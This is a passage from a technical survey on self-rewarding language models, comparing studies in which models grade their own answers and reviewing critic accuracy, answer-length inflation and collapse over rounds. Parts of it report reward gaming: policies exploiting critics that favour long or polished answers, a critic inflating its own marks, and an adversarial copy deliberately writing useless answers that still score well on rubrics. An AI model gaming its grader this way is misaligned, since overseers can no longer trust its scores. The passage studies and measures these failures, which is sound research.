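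The two self-graded rounds followed the procedure from the moon-landing example, with four answers per prompt and each answer's score averaged over three gradings. The main outside measure was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 marks answers to multi-turn questions out of 10. The last four rows of the table show results on benchmarks with answer keys. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the other three test science and general knowledge.

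| | Seed model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| Natural Questions | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| MMLU | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

The win rate doubled, and with 805 prompts its standard error is only 1.0 to 1.4 points, so GPT-4 clearly preferred the later models' answers. In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, the round 1 model beat the seed model 55.5% to 11.7%, and the round 2 model beat the round 1 model 47.7% to 12.5%. The rest were ties. Yuan and colleagues also compared each model with the baseline themselves on 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer, and the later models again had the larger advantage.

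It is harder to say how much of this is better content and how much is length. Answers grew most in round 2, by almost two-thirds, and people can prefer longer answers for the same reasons GPT-4 does. By contrast, three of the four scores on benchmarks with answer keys fell, and MMLU did not change. The GSM8K drop of 2.6 points is not much larger than chance would produce on its 1,319 test problems. Yuan and colleagues expected little benefit on these benchmarks because the Open Assistant prompts contain few reasoning tasks. They also point out that several of the benchmarks score the probability of fixed options instead of a written answer.

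"Self-Rewarding Language Models" reports AlpacaEval gains in most topic categories but not in mathematics and logical reasoning. It concludes that the method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has, which is close to the definition of sharpening.

In another ablation, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on 11,254 answers that the critic had scored a perfect 5, without pairing them with rejected answers. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. The gains in the main run therefore depended on the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair.

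### What happened to the critic

Yuan and colleagues tested the critic by having each model grade human-written answers from the evaluation set, which has an average of 2.85 ranked answers per prompt. They report pairwise accuracy, two rank correlations, how often the critic reproduced the whole human ranking ("exact match"), and how often an answer it scored 5 was the one people ranked first ("5-best").

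| | Baseline, no grading examples | Seed model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| 5-best | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Exact match | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

Pairwise accuracy rose by 16.6 points from the first column to the last. Fine-tuning on the human-filtered grading examples, before the loop started, accounted for 13.6 of those points, and the loop accounted for the other 3.0. In the last round, exact match did not change and 5-best fell by 1.1 points.

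The gains in correlation are split differently, with the grading examples raising Kendall's tau by only 0.020 and the loop raising it by 0.071. Tied scores probably explain the discrepancy. If a critic never gave two answers the same score, a pairwise accuracy of 78.7% would correspond to a tau of about 0.57, more than twice the reported value. The exact-match figures also suggest many ties. A random order without ties would match the human ranking for at least 22% of prompts with this many answers, but the best critic matched it for 14.3%. Yuan and colleagues do not state how they counted ties. If they left them out of pairwise accuracy, a critic that learned to spread its scores more widely could raise its correlation considerably while its accuracy on untied pairs barely changed. More distinct scores would give the loop more usable pairs without making any individual judgment more reliable.

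All of these measurements use a fixed set of answers that people wrote before the experiment, so they fill in one column of the checkpoint grid. During training, though, the critic compared the policy's own answers, which became much longer with each round. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how well it did that.

A better critic also had little opportunity to help in this experiment. The seed model labelled the 3,964 pairs of round 1, and the model from round 1 labelled the 6,942 pairs of round 2. The final critic, which was the most accurate, labelled no training pairs. If the 1.7-point improvement after round 1 carried over to the policy's own answers, the updated critic would have given about 118 more correct labels in round 2 than the seed critic. This small difference is unlikely to explain much of a 5-point rise in the win rate. Ordinary preference training with a critic that is right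 about four times in five is a simpler explanation.

### Is three points more than noise?

Yuan and colleagues give no error bars for the critic, but the size of the evaluation set allows a rough estimate. The "541 evaluation examples" could be 541 answers to about 190 prompts, or 541 prompts with an average of 2.85 answers each. The first is more likely, because each training example in the same format is one graded answer. At 2.85 answers per prompt, each prompt gives about 2.7 pairs, for a total of roughly 510 pairs on the first reading and 1,460 on the second.

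Pairs from the same prompt share answers, so they are not independent. The effective sample size lies somewhere between the number of prompts and the number of pairs. Since every critic graded the same answers, the standard error of the change also depends on how many verdicts differ between the seed critic and the final one. If that share is $d$ and there are $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error of a 3-point change is

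$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - 0.03^2}{n}}$$

The value of $d$ is unknown, so the table uses two possible values. The first, 9%, would mean that the final critic corrected 6% of verdicts and changed 3% from right to wrong. The second, 15%, is less favourable.

| Reading of "541 examples" | Independent comparisons | SE of one accuracy | SE of the change, 9% differ | SE of the change, 15% differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
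| Answers, counting prompts | 190 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Answers, counting pairs | 510 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Prompts, counting prompts | 541 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Prompts, counting pairs | 1,460 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

A 3.0-point change is significant at the 5% level if its standard error is below about 1.5 points. On the more likely reading, only the most favourable cell meets this condition, and that cell assumes all pairs are independent. On the other reading, three of the four cells meet it. Leaving out ties would shrink the sample and increase every standard error. Under the protocol, the result is "undetermined" because the critic may have improved by several points or not at all. Pairwise accuracy and the two correlations all rose, which is mild evidence of improvement, but they are calculated from the same scores on the same answers, so chance could have raised all three together. The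 13.6-point gain from the grading examples is more than three standard errors even in the worst case.

These estimates account only for the choice of evaluation examples. Yuan and colleagues ran the loop once, so we also don't know how much the critic would vary between training runs.

### Outside help and the five tests

The loop had more outside help than the term "self-rewarding" suggests. People wrote the 3,200 seed answers, and human rankings were used to filter the grading examples. Both went into the seed model, which the definition of bootstrapping allows. During the loop, Llama 2-Chat supplied the prompts, and Claude 2 helped to choose the stopping points by comparing checkpoints on 253 validation prompts every 200 steps. Choosing stopping points this way could have hidden a decline within a round.

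The experiment passes the first of the five tests, whether the policy improves on an outside measure, but with reservations. GPT-4 and the human judges preferred the later answers, but these were longer, and the answer-key benchmarks show no gain. The second test, whether the critic improves, is undetermined. The third and fourth tests need a run with a frozen critic and a comparison with best-of-N sampling from the seed model, and Yuan and colleagues did neither. The missing comparison matters a lot because, even with a frozen critic, two rounds could in principle reach the seed model's best of 16, which would be more than enough to explain the observed gains. On the fifth test, whether improvement continues, the win rate rose by 5.4 points in the first round and 5.1 in the second, which is encouraging, but two rounds are very few.

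Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary. They ran the loop in a single setting, and they listed the effect of further rounds, the growth in response length and the possibility of reward hacking as open questions. They also warned that using one language model to train and another to evaluate may need closer analysis.

### Repeating the loop on smaller models

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) closely repeated the procedure on Mistral-7B, which has a tenth as many parameters. They fine-tuned it on the LIMA dataset, 2,000 grading examples, and 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset generated by an OpenAI model. They then ran three self-graded rounds with 4,000 prompts each and four answers per prompt. They did the same with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions.

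Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) also repeated the experiment, as a baseline for their method, DICE, in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They used the same marking scheme but sampled 16 answers per prompt. They started from Zephyr, which derives from Mistral-7B, and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, both already trained with DPO on a large preference dataset. They gave these models no grading examples because both could already follow the grading instructions.

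Both papers report AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of the win rate if answer length had no influence. Yuan and colleagues reported only the raw rate.

| Length-controlled win rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
| Zephyr | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
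| Llama 3 8B | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |

Three of the four models peaked after one round, and all four scored below their peak after the third. With 805 prompts, many of the changes between rounds are within the noise, but Llama 3's 4.9-point fall in round 3 is not, and it left the model below its starting point. Yuan and colleagues stopped after two self-graded rounds, so their experiment could not have shown a fall in the third. Chen and colleagues suggest that reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed to the decline in their runs. This cannot explain the Mistral results, because Zhou and colleagues sampled prompts afresh each round.

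Mistral-7B-Instruct's raw win rate rose in every round, from 16.14% to 28.44%, while its average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. This is much like the original result on Llama 2 70B, but Mistral's length-controlled win rate gained only half a point overall. The 70B model's gains may also have come mostly from longer answers; the raw win rates from 2024 are not enough to tell.

The critics in the Mistral runs were weak. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the critics based on Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct were right about 50% and 60% of the time, excluding ties. Zhou and colleagues also compared the prompted critic with the implicit critic in every DPO-trained model. DPO makes preferred answers more probable, so $\beta \log \rho(y)$ from its loss can serve as a score for an answer $y$. On newly generated pairs, the prompted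 and implicit critics of Mistral-7B disagreed 49.5% of the time after round 1 and 52.5% after round 3. If their errors were independent, this would mean that at least one of them did no better than chance.

When a separate, frozen reward model replaced the prompted critic in the same three-round loop on Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose in every round, from 10.18% to 15.91%. The loop can therefore sustain gains on a small model if the labels are good enough. The implicit critic also did better than the prompted one, raising the win rate from 10.66% to 14.15%.

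Chen and colleagues built DICE on this implicit critic. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, the critic agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same preference data. DICE also subtracts a length penalty from each score and mixes some of the original preference data back into training. After two rounds, it had raised Llama 3's length-controlled win rate from 18.20% to 27.55%, well above the prompted critic's best result, but in the third round the rate fell to 20.61%. Starting with a better critic and reusing outside preference labels raised the peak but did not prevent the decline.

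### A loop that collapses, and a remedy

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran the loop for longer and graded the results with answer keys. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model of about 7 billion parameters on roughly 3,400 Open Assistant examples, then ran five self-graded rounds. The prompts came mostly from the training sets of five benchmarks in science, common sense and mathematics, without the answers. Their standard loop used the implicit critic because they considered models of this size too weak to grade by prompt. When they tested a prompted critic, the model got worse from the first round.

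| Average accuracy on five benchmarks, Llama 3 | Seed model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-rewarding loop | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

The standard loop gained less than a point in its first round and finished 11.7 points below the seed model. Llama 2 7B declined sooner, falling from 49.35 to 40.08 in two rounds. With an external reward model, supplemented with the benchmarks' answer labels, the same Llama 2 model rose to 59.35 in two rounds. Whether the loop helped again depended on the quality of the critic.

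Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to overconfident labels. When two answers are about equally good, the critic must still call one of them better, and the model then trains on an arbitrary preference as if it were certain. Their remedy, CREAM, estimates how far the labels can be trusted by asking whether the previous round's critic would have given the same ones. Both critics rank the same five answers to each prompt, and the consistency rate $C$ is the average share of answer pairs that they put in the same order. If they agree on eight of the ten pairs, for example, the rate for that prompt is 0.8. The loss then combines the pair as labelled with the same pair reversed:

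$$\mathcal{L} = C \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1 - C) \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

The ordinary DPO loss keeps pushing the two answers apart, no matter how confident the model already is. With the combined loss, the push is proportional to $C - p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability that the labelled winner is better. At $C = 0.8$, training stops widening the gap once $p$ reaches 0.8. This is a form of label smoothing, a standard technique for training on labels that may be wrong.

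CREAM prevented the collapse, and on Llama 3 it added 3.4 points by the third round before levelling off. But successive critics can be consistent without being accurate, since both may make the same mistake. The critic's ranking accuracy stayed at or below 70%, which Wang and colleagues call unsatisfying. They also report an average consistency of 0.39 at the start of the Llama 3 run. Taken at face value, that figure would give the reversed label the larger weight, so the first round's improvement would be hard to credit to the critic's judgement.

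On Llama 2, a fixed value of $C$, chosen by hand, gave a score of 49.95 after two rounds, compared with 50.51 for CREAM and 40.08 for the standard loop. Nearly all of CREAM's improvement over the standard loop therefore came from trusting all labels less. On Llama 3, the fixed value gave 81.29 and CREAM 83.37, so measuring consistency did help there.

These repeats used much smaller models, so they do not refute the result on Llama 2 70B, where the critic may start out good enough to support more rounds. They suggest that in a loop with a weak critic, the model improves for a round or two at most and then gets worse, and they show little sign of a critic improving itself. In the Mistral-7B-Instruct run, accuracy on the pairs where the prompted and implicit critics agreed fell from round to round. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), in which the critic grades individual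 reasoning steps, reports that judging accuracy rose, then fell, then rose again without any new grading data.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the critic may fail to improve because the loop doesn't train it to grade. The preference pairs contain only answers to prompts, so any gain in grading has to be a side effect of following instructions better. Meta-Rewarding, a later variant, adds pairs of gradings to the training data.

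## Training the critic inside the loop

Several later systems train the critic deliberately instead of relying on its grading to improve as a side effect. This requires a way to tell, without asking a person, which of two gradings is better or which of two answers the critic should prefer. Some systems use the model's own judgments, while others generate the two answers so that the designers can predict which will be better.

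### Grading the gradings

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had the model judge its own judgements. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and fine-tuned it on the human-filtered grading examples from the Llama 2 experiment. Each of the four rounds used 5,000 prompts, which again came from Llama 2-Chat. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer eleven times on the five-point marking scheme. The answer's score was the average of its eleven grades.

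To train the critic, the loop picks the answer to each prompt whose eleven scores vary the most, because the critic is least certain about that answer. The model then compares the eleven gradings two at a time and judges which is more accurate under the marking scheme. There are 55 pairs, and the model judges each in both orders because it may favour whichever grading comes first. A weighting offsets some of that preference. If the grading shown first wins 60% of the time, a win for the grading shown first counts as 0.4 and a win for the one shown second counts as 0.6.

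From these results the loop calculates an Elo score $\varepsilon$ for each grading, much as chess federations rate players. The scores are the ones that best fit the results under the model

$$P(m \text{ beats } n) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n}}$$

so a grading one unit above another should win about 73% of the time. The highest- and lowest-rated gradings form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on it just as it does on a pair of answers. Wu and colleagues drop pairs in which the preferred grading is very long, because the model also favours wordy gradings.

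They also changed how the loop picks pairs of answers, to stop answers from getting longer. The loop now prefers the shortest of the answers scoring near the top, rather than always the top-scoring one, and rejects the longest of those scoring near the bottom. A parameter $\rho$ defines "near" as a share of the range of scores for a prompt. If the scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the preferred answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.4, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 4.2. This worked well, with the average answer growing only from 1,943 characters before the loop to 2,003 after four rounds.

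The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 25.47% to 39.44%. Wu and colleagues also ran an ordinary self-rewarding loop with the same length control but no training on gradings, and it reached 35.49%, so most of the gain did not need a trained critic. The remaining four points suggest that training the critic helped, but they are not conclusive because each rate has a standard error of up to 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, the run with the trained critic finished at 29.1% and the ordinary loop at 27.3%, with 95% intervals of about two points either side. The ordinary loop's AlpacaEval score also rose in all four rounds, unlike in the repeats on Mistral, Zephyr and Llama 3. This suggests that length control and heavier averaging of the grades fix part of what went wrong in those repeats.

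Wu and colleagues tested the critic in three ways. In the first test, GPT-4 compared pairs of answers from the original Llama 3, and they kept the 170 pairs where its verdict was the same whichever answer came first. In the second, each critic scored seven answers from the original Llama 3, and GPT-4 compared the critic's best and worst. The third used human rankings of 580 answers to 190 Open Assistant prompts. The table shows percent agreement, where "trained" means Meta-Rewarding and "ordinary" means the loop without training on gradings. Ties count as half in the GPT-4 tests.

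| | Original Llama 3 | Seed model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, fixed pairs, trained | 55.95 | 51.48 | 56.54 | 55.05 | 58.63 | 57.44 |
| GPT-4, fixed pairs, ordinary | 55.95 | 51.48 | 56.54 | 52.67 | 55.65 | 52.97 |
| GPT-4, critic's own best and worst, trained | 55.80 | 61.66 | 60.06 | 61.57 | 63.43 | 64.50 |
| GPT-4, critic's own best and worst, ordinary | 55.80 | 61.66 | 55.17 | 54.89 | 61.13 | 64.44 |
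| Human rankings, trained | 62.81 | 63.20 | 57.73 | 66.64 | 63.35 | 62.96 |
| Human rankings, ordinary | 62.81 | 63.20 | 63.04 | 64.14 | 60.23 | 61.48 |

On the fixed pairs, the trained critic scored 6.0 points higher than the seed model. But the grading examples had first lowered its score by 4.5 points, so it ended only 1.5 points above the original Llama 3. With 170 pairs, the standard error of a single rate is about 3.8 points. The gain over the seed model is therefore borderline, and the final 57.4% is only about two standard errors above chance (50%).

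The test on the critic's own best and worst answers is closer to how the loop uses the critic. On this test, the trained critic led by almost 7 points after round 2, but the ordinary loop's critic had caught up by round 4. Training on gradings seems to have prevented an early dip in the critic's performance without changing its final level.

Agreement with people fell by 5.5 points, rose by 8.9, and then fell to just below its starting value. The Spearman correlation followed the same pattern, going from 0.321 to 0.210, 0.382, 0.329 and 0.326. The standard error of each agreement rate is roughly 2 to 3.5 points, depending on how independent the answers to the same prompt are, so the peak in round 2 could be partly due to chance. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the improvement as slowing in later rounds, but agreement with people fell after round 2.

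Wu and colleagues attribute the late decline to a growing difference between the model's own answers and the human-written ones in the test. Another possible cause is the end of training on gradings, which they did only in rounds 1 and 2. Agreement with people started to fall when that training stopped. But agreement with GPT-4 on the fixed pairs rose in the same round, so neither explanation fits all the results.

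They stopped training on gradings because the model had become a poor judge of them. It preferred the grading with the higher mark 63% of the time in round 1 and 98% of the time in round 2, so by then nearly every pair trained the critic to give higher marks. After two rounds, the average mark for the same set of answers had risen from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. Pairwise agreement can't detect this inflation. The critic also started giving marks such as 4.75, against its instructions, and these finer marks may have incidentally raised agreement by producing fewer ties.

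None of these tests used answers from the current policy, and the experiment had no frozen critic. The ordinary loop can't serve as a frozen-critic comparison because it also grades with its latest weights.

### Comparing single reasoning steps

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues applied the critic to individual steps of a mathematical solution, arguing that long solutions are hard to score consistently. In their test, GPT-4o's comparisons of two steps agreed with people's judgments at a rate of 0.88, while its scores for whole solutions agreed at a rate of only 0.32.

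The model writes six candidates for each step of a solution and compares every candidate with the others. It continues from the candidate with the most wins. That candidate and the one with the fewest wins form a preference pair for DPO. If all six tie, the model goes back one step and tries again.

The critic's initial training relied heavily on human labels and other models. Zhang and colleagues first trained a separate reward model on PRM800K, a public set of human labels for reasoning steps, and used it to select pairs of good and bad steps. OpenAI's o1 then compared the steps in each pair and explained its verdict. The researchers kept the 4,679 pairs on which o1 agreed with the reward model in both orders, set aside 500 for testing, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Math models on the rest, along with 28,889 worked solutions. The three self-graded rounds that followed contained no grading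 data, so any improvement in the critic had to come from the model getting better at mathematics.

| Accuracy on 500 pairs of steps | Before fine-tuning | Seed model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model | 57.2% | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 72B model | 73.4% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.6% |

The large rise in the critics' accuracy came from fine-tuning on outside data, before the loop began. During the loop, the 7B critic went from 464 correct verdicts to 458, 460 and 461, and the 72B critic from 478 to 479, 476 and 478. The standard error of each rate is about one percentage point, or five verdicts, so these counts are consistent with no change. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless describe accuracy as rising, falling and rising again, and suggest that getting better at mathematics eventually makes a model better at judging.

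The test pairs also stayed the same while the policy changed. On the MATH benchmark, the 72B model's solutions shrank from 8.4 steps to 5.5, and the average step grew from 61 to 97 in length. By the last round, the critic was comparing much longer steps than at the start, and its accuracy on those is unknown. The test labels came from the same sources as the training labels, so high agreement partly means that the critic learned to copy o1 and the reward model.

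The 72B policy's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 60.6%, while the average for an ordinary self-rewarding loop fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. But about four-fifths of the rise came from eight more correct answers on two small competitions, which have 30 and 40 problems. The average gain on the four larger benchmarks was 1.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also had the 72B seed model use its own critic to choose among six candidates at every step, without further training. This averages 70.0% on the four larger benchmarks, compared with 70.6% for the final model answering without search. The loop therefore added little to what the seed model could already reach by searching, which looks like sharpening. They did not run the loop with a frozen critic, but the critic hardly changed, so freezing it would probably have made little difference.

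### Rewarding consistent verdicts

In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic without also training a policy. The critic reads a question and two answers, writes a critique and names the better answer. The training pairs come from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, but the rewards do not use the human labels.

The critic instead judges each pair eight times, and the method derives a label from these verdicts and from the labels it gave the same pair earlier in training. With $y_j = 1$ for a verdict in favour of the second answer and $-1$ for the first, the label is

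$$\hat{y} = \text{sgn}\Big(\tfrac{1}{8}\textstyle\sum_{j} y_j + \text{average of earlier labels}\Big)$$

Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first answer. Counting each verdict for the first answer as −1 and each for the second as +1, the average is −0.25. If two of three earlier labels favoured the second answer, their average is +0.33, and the new label favours the second answer even though most of the current verdicts favour the first. Verdicts that match the label receive a reward of 1, and the others receive −1. A matching verdict receives another 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the rest.

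Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five benchmarks of answer pairs rose from 70.9% to 73.5%. When Liang and colleagues trained the same model with rewards from the human labels, it reached 72.5%. A majority vote gave 71.7%. The improvement over the untrained model is too large to be sampling noise on at least one benchmark, RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.6% on 2,985 pairs. The lead over training on human labels is less certain, and on RewardBench it is 0.2 points.

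A critic can learn from its own opinion by training towards the majority of its verdicts on each pair. If it is right on a given pair 70% of the time and its verdicts are independent, the majority of eight verdicts is right 87% of the time, with ties broken at random, so the training makes the critic more reliable. On a pair where it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time, and the same training makes it worse. This is sharpening applied to the critic, and it helps as long as the critic is right more than half the time on most pairs.

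A critic that picks a different answer when the two answers swap places must be wrong in one of the orders. Liang and colleagues counted a verdict on RewardBench as correct only if it was right in both orders, and their method raised Qwen3-4B from 69.7% to 74.2%, compared with 71.4% for human labels. A critic can be consistent and still be wrong, however. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness".

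*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows how systematic errors limit what a model gains from training on its own answers. Fine-tuning a model on solutions that matched its own majority answer raised its MATH-500 score by 1.5 points. Solutions that matched a consensus of other models raised it by 4.5 points, and solutions that matched the answer key raised it by 5.5. The consensus can filter out mistakes that the model repeats, because other models make different ones.

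Rewarding critiques for being similar has the same weakness, because similar critiques can all be unsound. Even a correct verdict may rest on bad reasons. *R-Align* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to check two critics' justifications on HelpSteer3 pairs, and it found correct verdicts with unsound justifications at a rate of 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. All of these count as successes when a critic is scored only on its agreement with an oracle.

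The accuracy of ConsistRM's labels rose from 80.25% to 91.50% over 320 training steps, but another experiment makes it doubtful that this caused the gains. When Liang and colleagues removed every pair with a wrong label and trained again, the average went from 73.5% to 73.3%. Together with the result for human labels, this suggests that the critic benefited more from becoming steady than from learning which answers are better.

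Liang and colleagues still used human labels to select the training set, though not to set the rewards. Before training, they removed the pairs on which the model matched the human verdict in all eight attempts. Because the experiment involved no policy, it doesn't show whether a better policy makes a better critic, or whether the improved critic would be useful to a policy.

### Labels that follow from how the answers were made

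J-Zero is the only one of these four systems with a comparison between an updated critic and a frozen one, and the updated Judge did better. The Judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained extensively on preference data curated by people and language models. The Challenger and Solver began as Qwen3-4B-Base.

In each round, Chu and colleagues train the Judge on roughly 500 pairs. Half rank the Solver's answer above the Challenger's, and half rank an answer assembled from subtasks above a single attempt. The loss is

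$$\mathcal{L}_J = -\log \sigma\big(J(x, y^+) - J(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $J$ is the Judge's score and $y^+$ the answer assumed to be better. It has the same form as the DPO loss, with scores in place of log-probability ratios. The Judge's own opinion never enters the labels, so the loop doesn't directly reinforce its biases.

But the assumed order is often wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's in 87.9% of comparisons in the first round, but in only about 66% by the end. Chu and colleagues think this share fell because the tasks became too hard for either model to answer well. Claude's preference for the assembled answers rose from 21.1% to between 70 and 80%. Since the Judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, only about 55% of its training labels matched Claude's preferences in the first round, rising to about 70% later.

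Chu and colleagues tested every version of the Judge on RM-Bench, which has more than a thousand prompts and answers whose relative quality is known. Average accuracy rose in every round, from 92.61% to 93.95%. The better answer is more elaborate than the worse one in RM-Bench's Easy pairs, plainer in its Hard pairs, and similar in style in its Normal pairs. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, more than sampling noise would explain. Accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 97.40% to 96.66%, and on Normal pairs it changed by 0.01 points.

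The results suggest that the Judge gave less weight to style, which is a narrower conclusion than Chu and colleagues' claim that it became a stronger reward model where it matters most. A critic that changed only in this way would do better on Hard pairs, slightly worse on Easy pairs and the same on Normal pairs. The Judge's results fit this pattern. The gap between its Easy and Hard accuracy narrowed from 12.3 points to 6.8, and it showed no sign of progress on Normal pairs, where style was equal. These results are not evidence that the Judge learned to recognize better content. Giving less weight to style is still valuable, because a policy can exploit a critic that rewards polish. It would also explain how the Judge could improve in the first round with labels that were barely better than chance, if those labels at least didn't favour the more polished answer.

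The benefit to the policy also depends on which Judge the loop starts with. With a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Judge, updating raised the overall average by 1.66 points, compared with 3.05 for the larger one. Surprisingly, the small frozen Judge produced a better Solver on open-ended tasks than the large frozen one, at 19.58 against 16.37. That 3.2-point difference is not far short of the 4.44 points gained by updating the large Judge. Updating helped with both Judges, but measuring how much would require repeated runs.

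### Improving the marking scheme instead

A critic can also improve without changing its weights if it receives better instructions. *EvoLM* (2026) keeps the critic's weights fixed and trains a second component to write a rubric for each question. That component's reward is how accurately the critic's rubric-based scores rank pairs of the policy's answers.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics by trying to exploit them, and repairs the ones that fail. A model writes a medical task and a rubric. A second copy is given the rubric and writes an answer that scores as high as possible while being as useless as possible. A third copy answers honestly without the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the useless one by at least 0.20, the rubric needs repair. Nearly 99% of the generated rubrics could be exploited,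 often because an answer can meet a criterion such as "mentions that..." by naming a topic without saying anything useful about it.

To repair a rubric, the model proposes new criteria. The loop keeps a positive criterion only if the honest answer meets it and the useless one does not, and a negative criterion only if the reverse is true. After at most two repairs, the policy trains on the task. The loop also rewrites its instructions for future rubrics based on the exploits it has found.

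In one setting, a frozen copy of the 9B model filled every role except the policy. On HealthBench Professional, a set of physician-written tasks and rubrics, the trained policy scored 10.3 points higher than one trained on unrepaired rubrics. In a related setting that used a GPT model, the gain was 10.9 points, of which the adversary contributed 2.7. Most of the rest came from revising the instructions for tasks and rubrics during training.

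Dai and colleagues supplied medical references and a description of the benchmark, and the loop compared statistics of its tasks with the benchmark's. Apart from that, it used no human labels. The result complicates the frozen-critic test, because freezing a critic's weights is not enough if its marking scheme continues to improve. It also isn't bootstrapping in the full sense, because the adversary and the repairer are copies of the original model and don't become more capable as the policy does.

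### How strong is the case that critics improve?

The largest gain comes from *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024). Llama 3 70B Instruct judged synthetic pairs of answers, built so that the better one was known in advance. It was then trained on its correct judgements, and the improved critic repeated the process. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%, a gain of more than ten standard errors, without any human preference labels. The same model trained on 10,000 human-labelled comparisons reached 85.6%.

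*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) connects such a critic to a policy by alternating between training a verifier for mathematical proofs and using it to train the model that writes them. As the proofs become harder to check, the system spends more computation on checking them and trains the verifier on the resulting labels, with no human annotation at this stage. A separate check on the verifier's criticisms reduces the number of errors the verifier invents. The paper describes this as a sustainable cycle in which the verifier and the proof-writing model improve each other.

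Together with J-Zero's frozen-critic run, these results are good evidence that a critic can improve without new human labels, and that a policy can benefit. But both the synthetic pairs and J-Zero's pairs depend on a rule that people devised to determine which answer is better. That rule is outside supervision, even if nobody labels individual answers. The critic can learn from it only the distinctions built into the pairs, and J-Zero's first round shows that the rule can be mostly wrong about one kind of pair. When the model had to supply the judgement itself, as in Meta-Rewarding, its agreement with people was the same at the end of training as at the start. The critic that was supposed to improve through better mathematics also stayed level.

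Few of these critics were tested on the answers that matter most, the new ones the model produces during training. Meta-Rewarding, the step-level critic, ConsistRM and J-Zero all reported accuracy on fixed sets of answers. Chu and colleagues did have Claude compare fresh answers in every round, but they used its verdicts to check the training labels, not the Judge's scores. A critic's accuracy on one set of answers may not hold on later ones. VeriFine's critic, for example, tracked human scores well on early driving cases but hardly at all on selected later ones. J-Zero's saved models could be used to check for this directly. Each version of the Judge could score the answers of every version of the Solver, and an oracle that played no part in training could rank the same answers.

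## Mathematics without an answer key

A competition mathematics problem usually has one final answer, so an answer key is an exact oracle for the critic's verdicts. Researchers can run a self-rewarding loop on the problems alone and use the key only to audit it. In most of these loops, the model solves each problem many times, and the critic is either a vote among the answers or the model's confidence in them, not a grade the model is asked to give.

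### How a vote becomes a reward

The loop samples a batch of solutions to a problem and extracts the final answer from each. Solutions that end in the most common answer receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. Reinforcement learning then makes each solution more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average for the batch.

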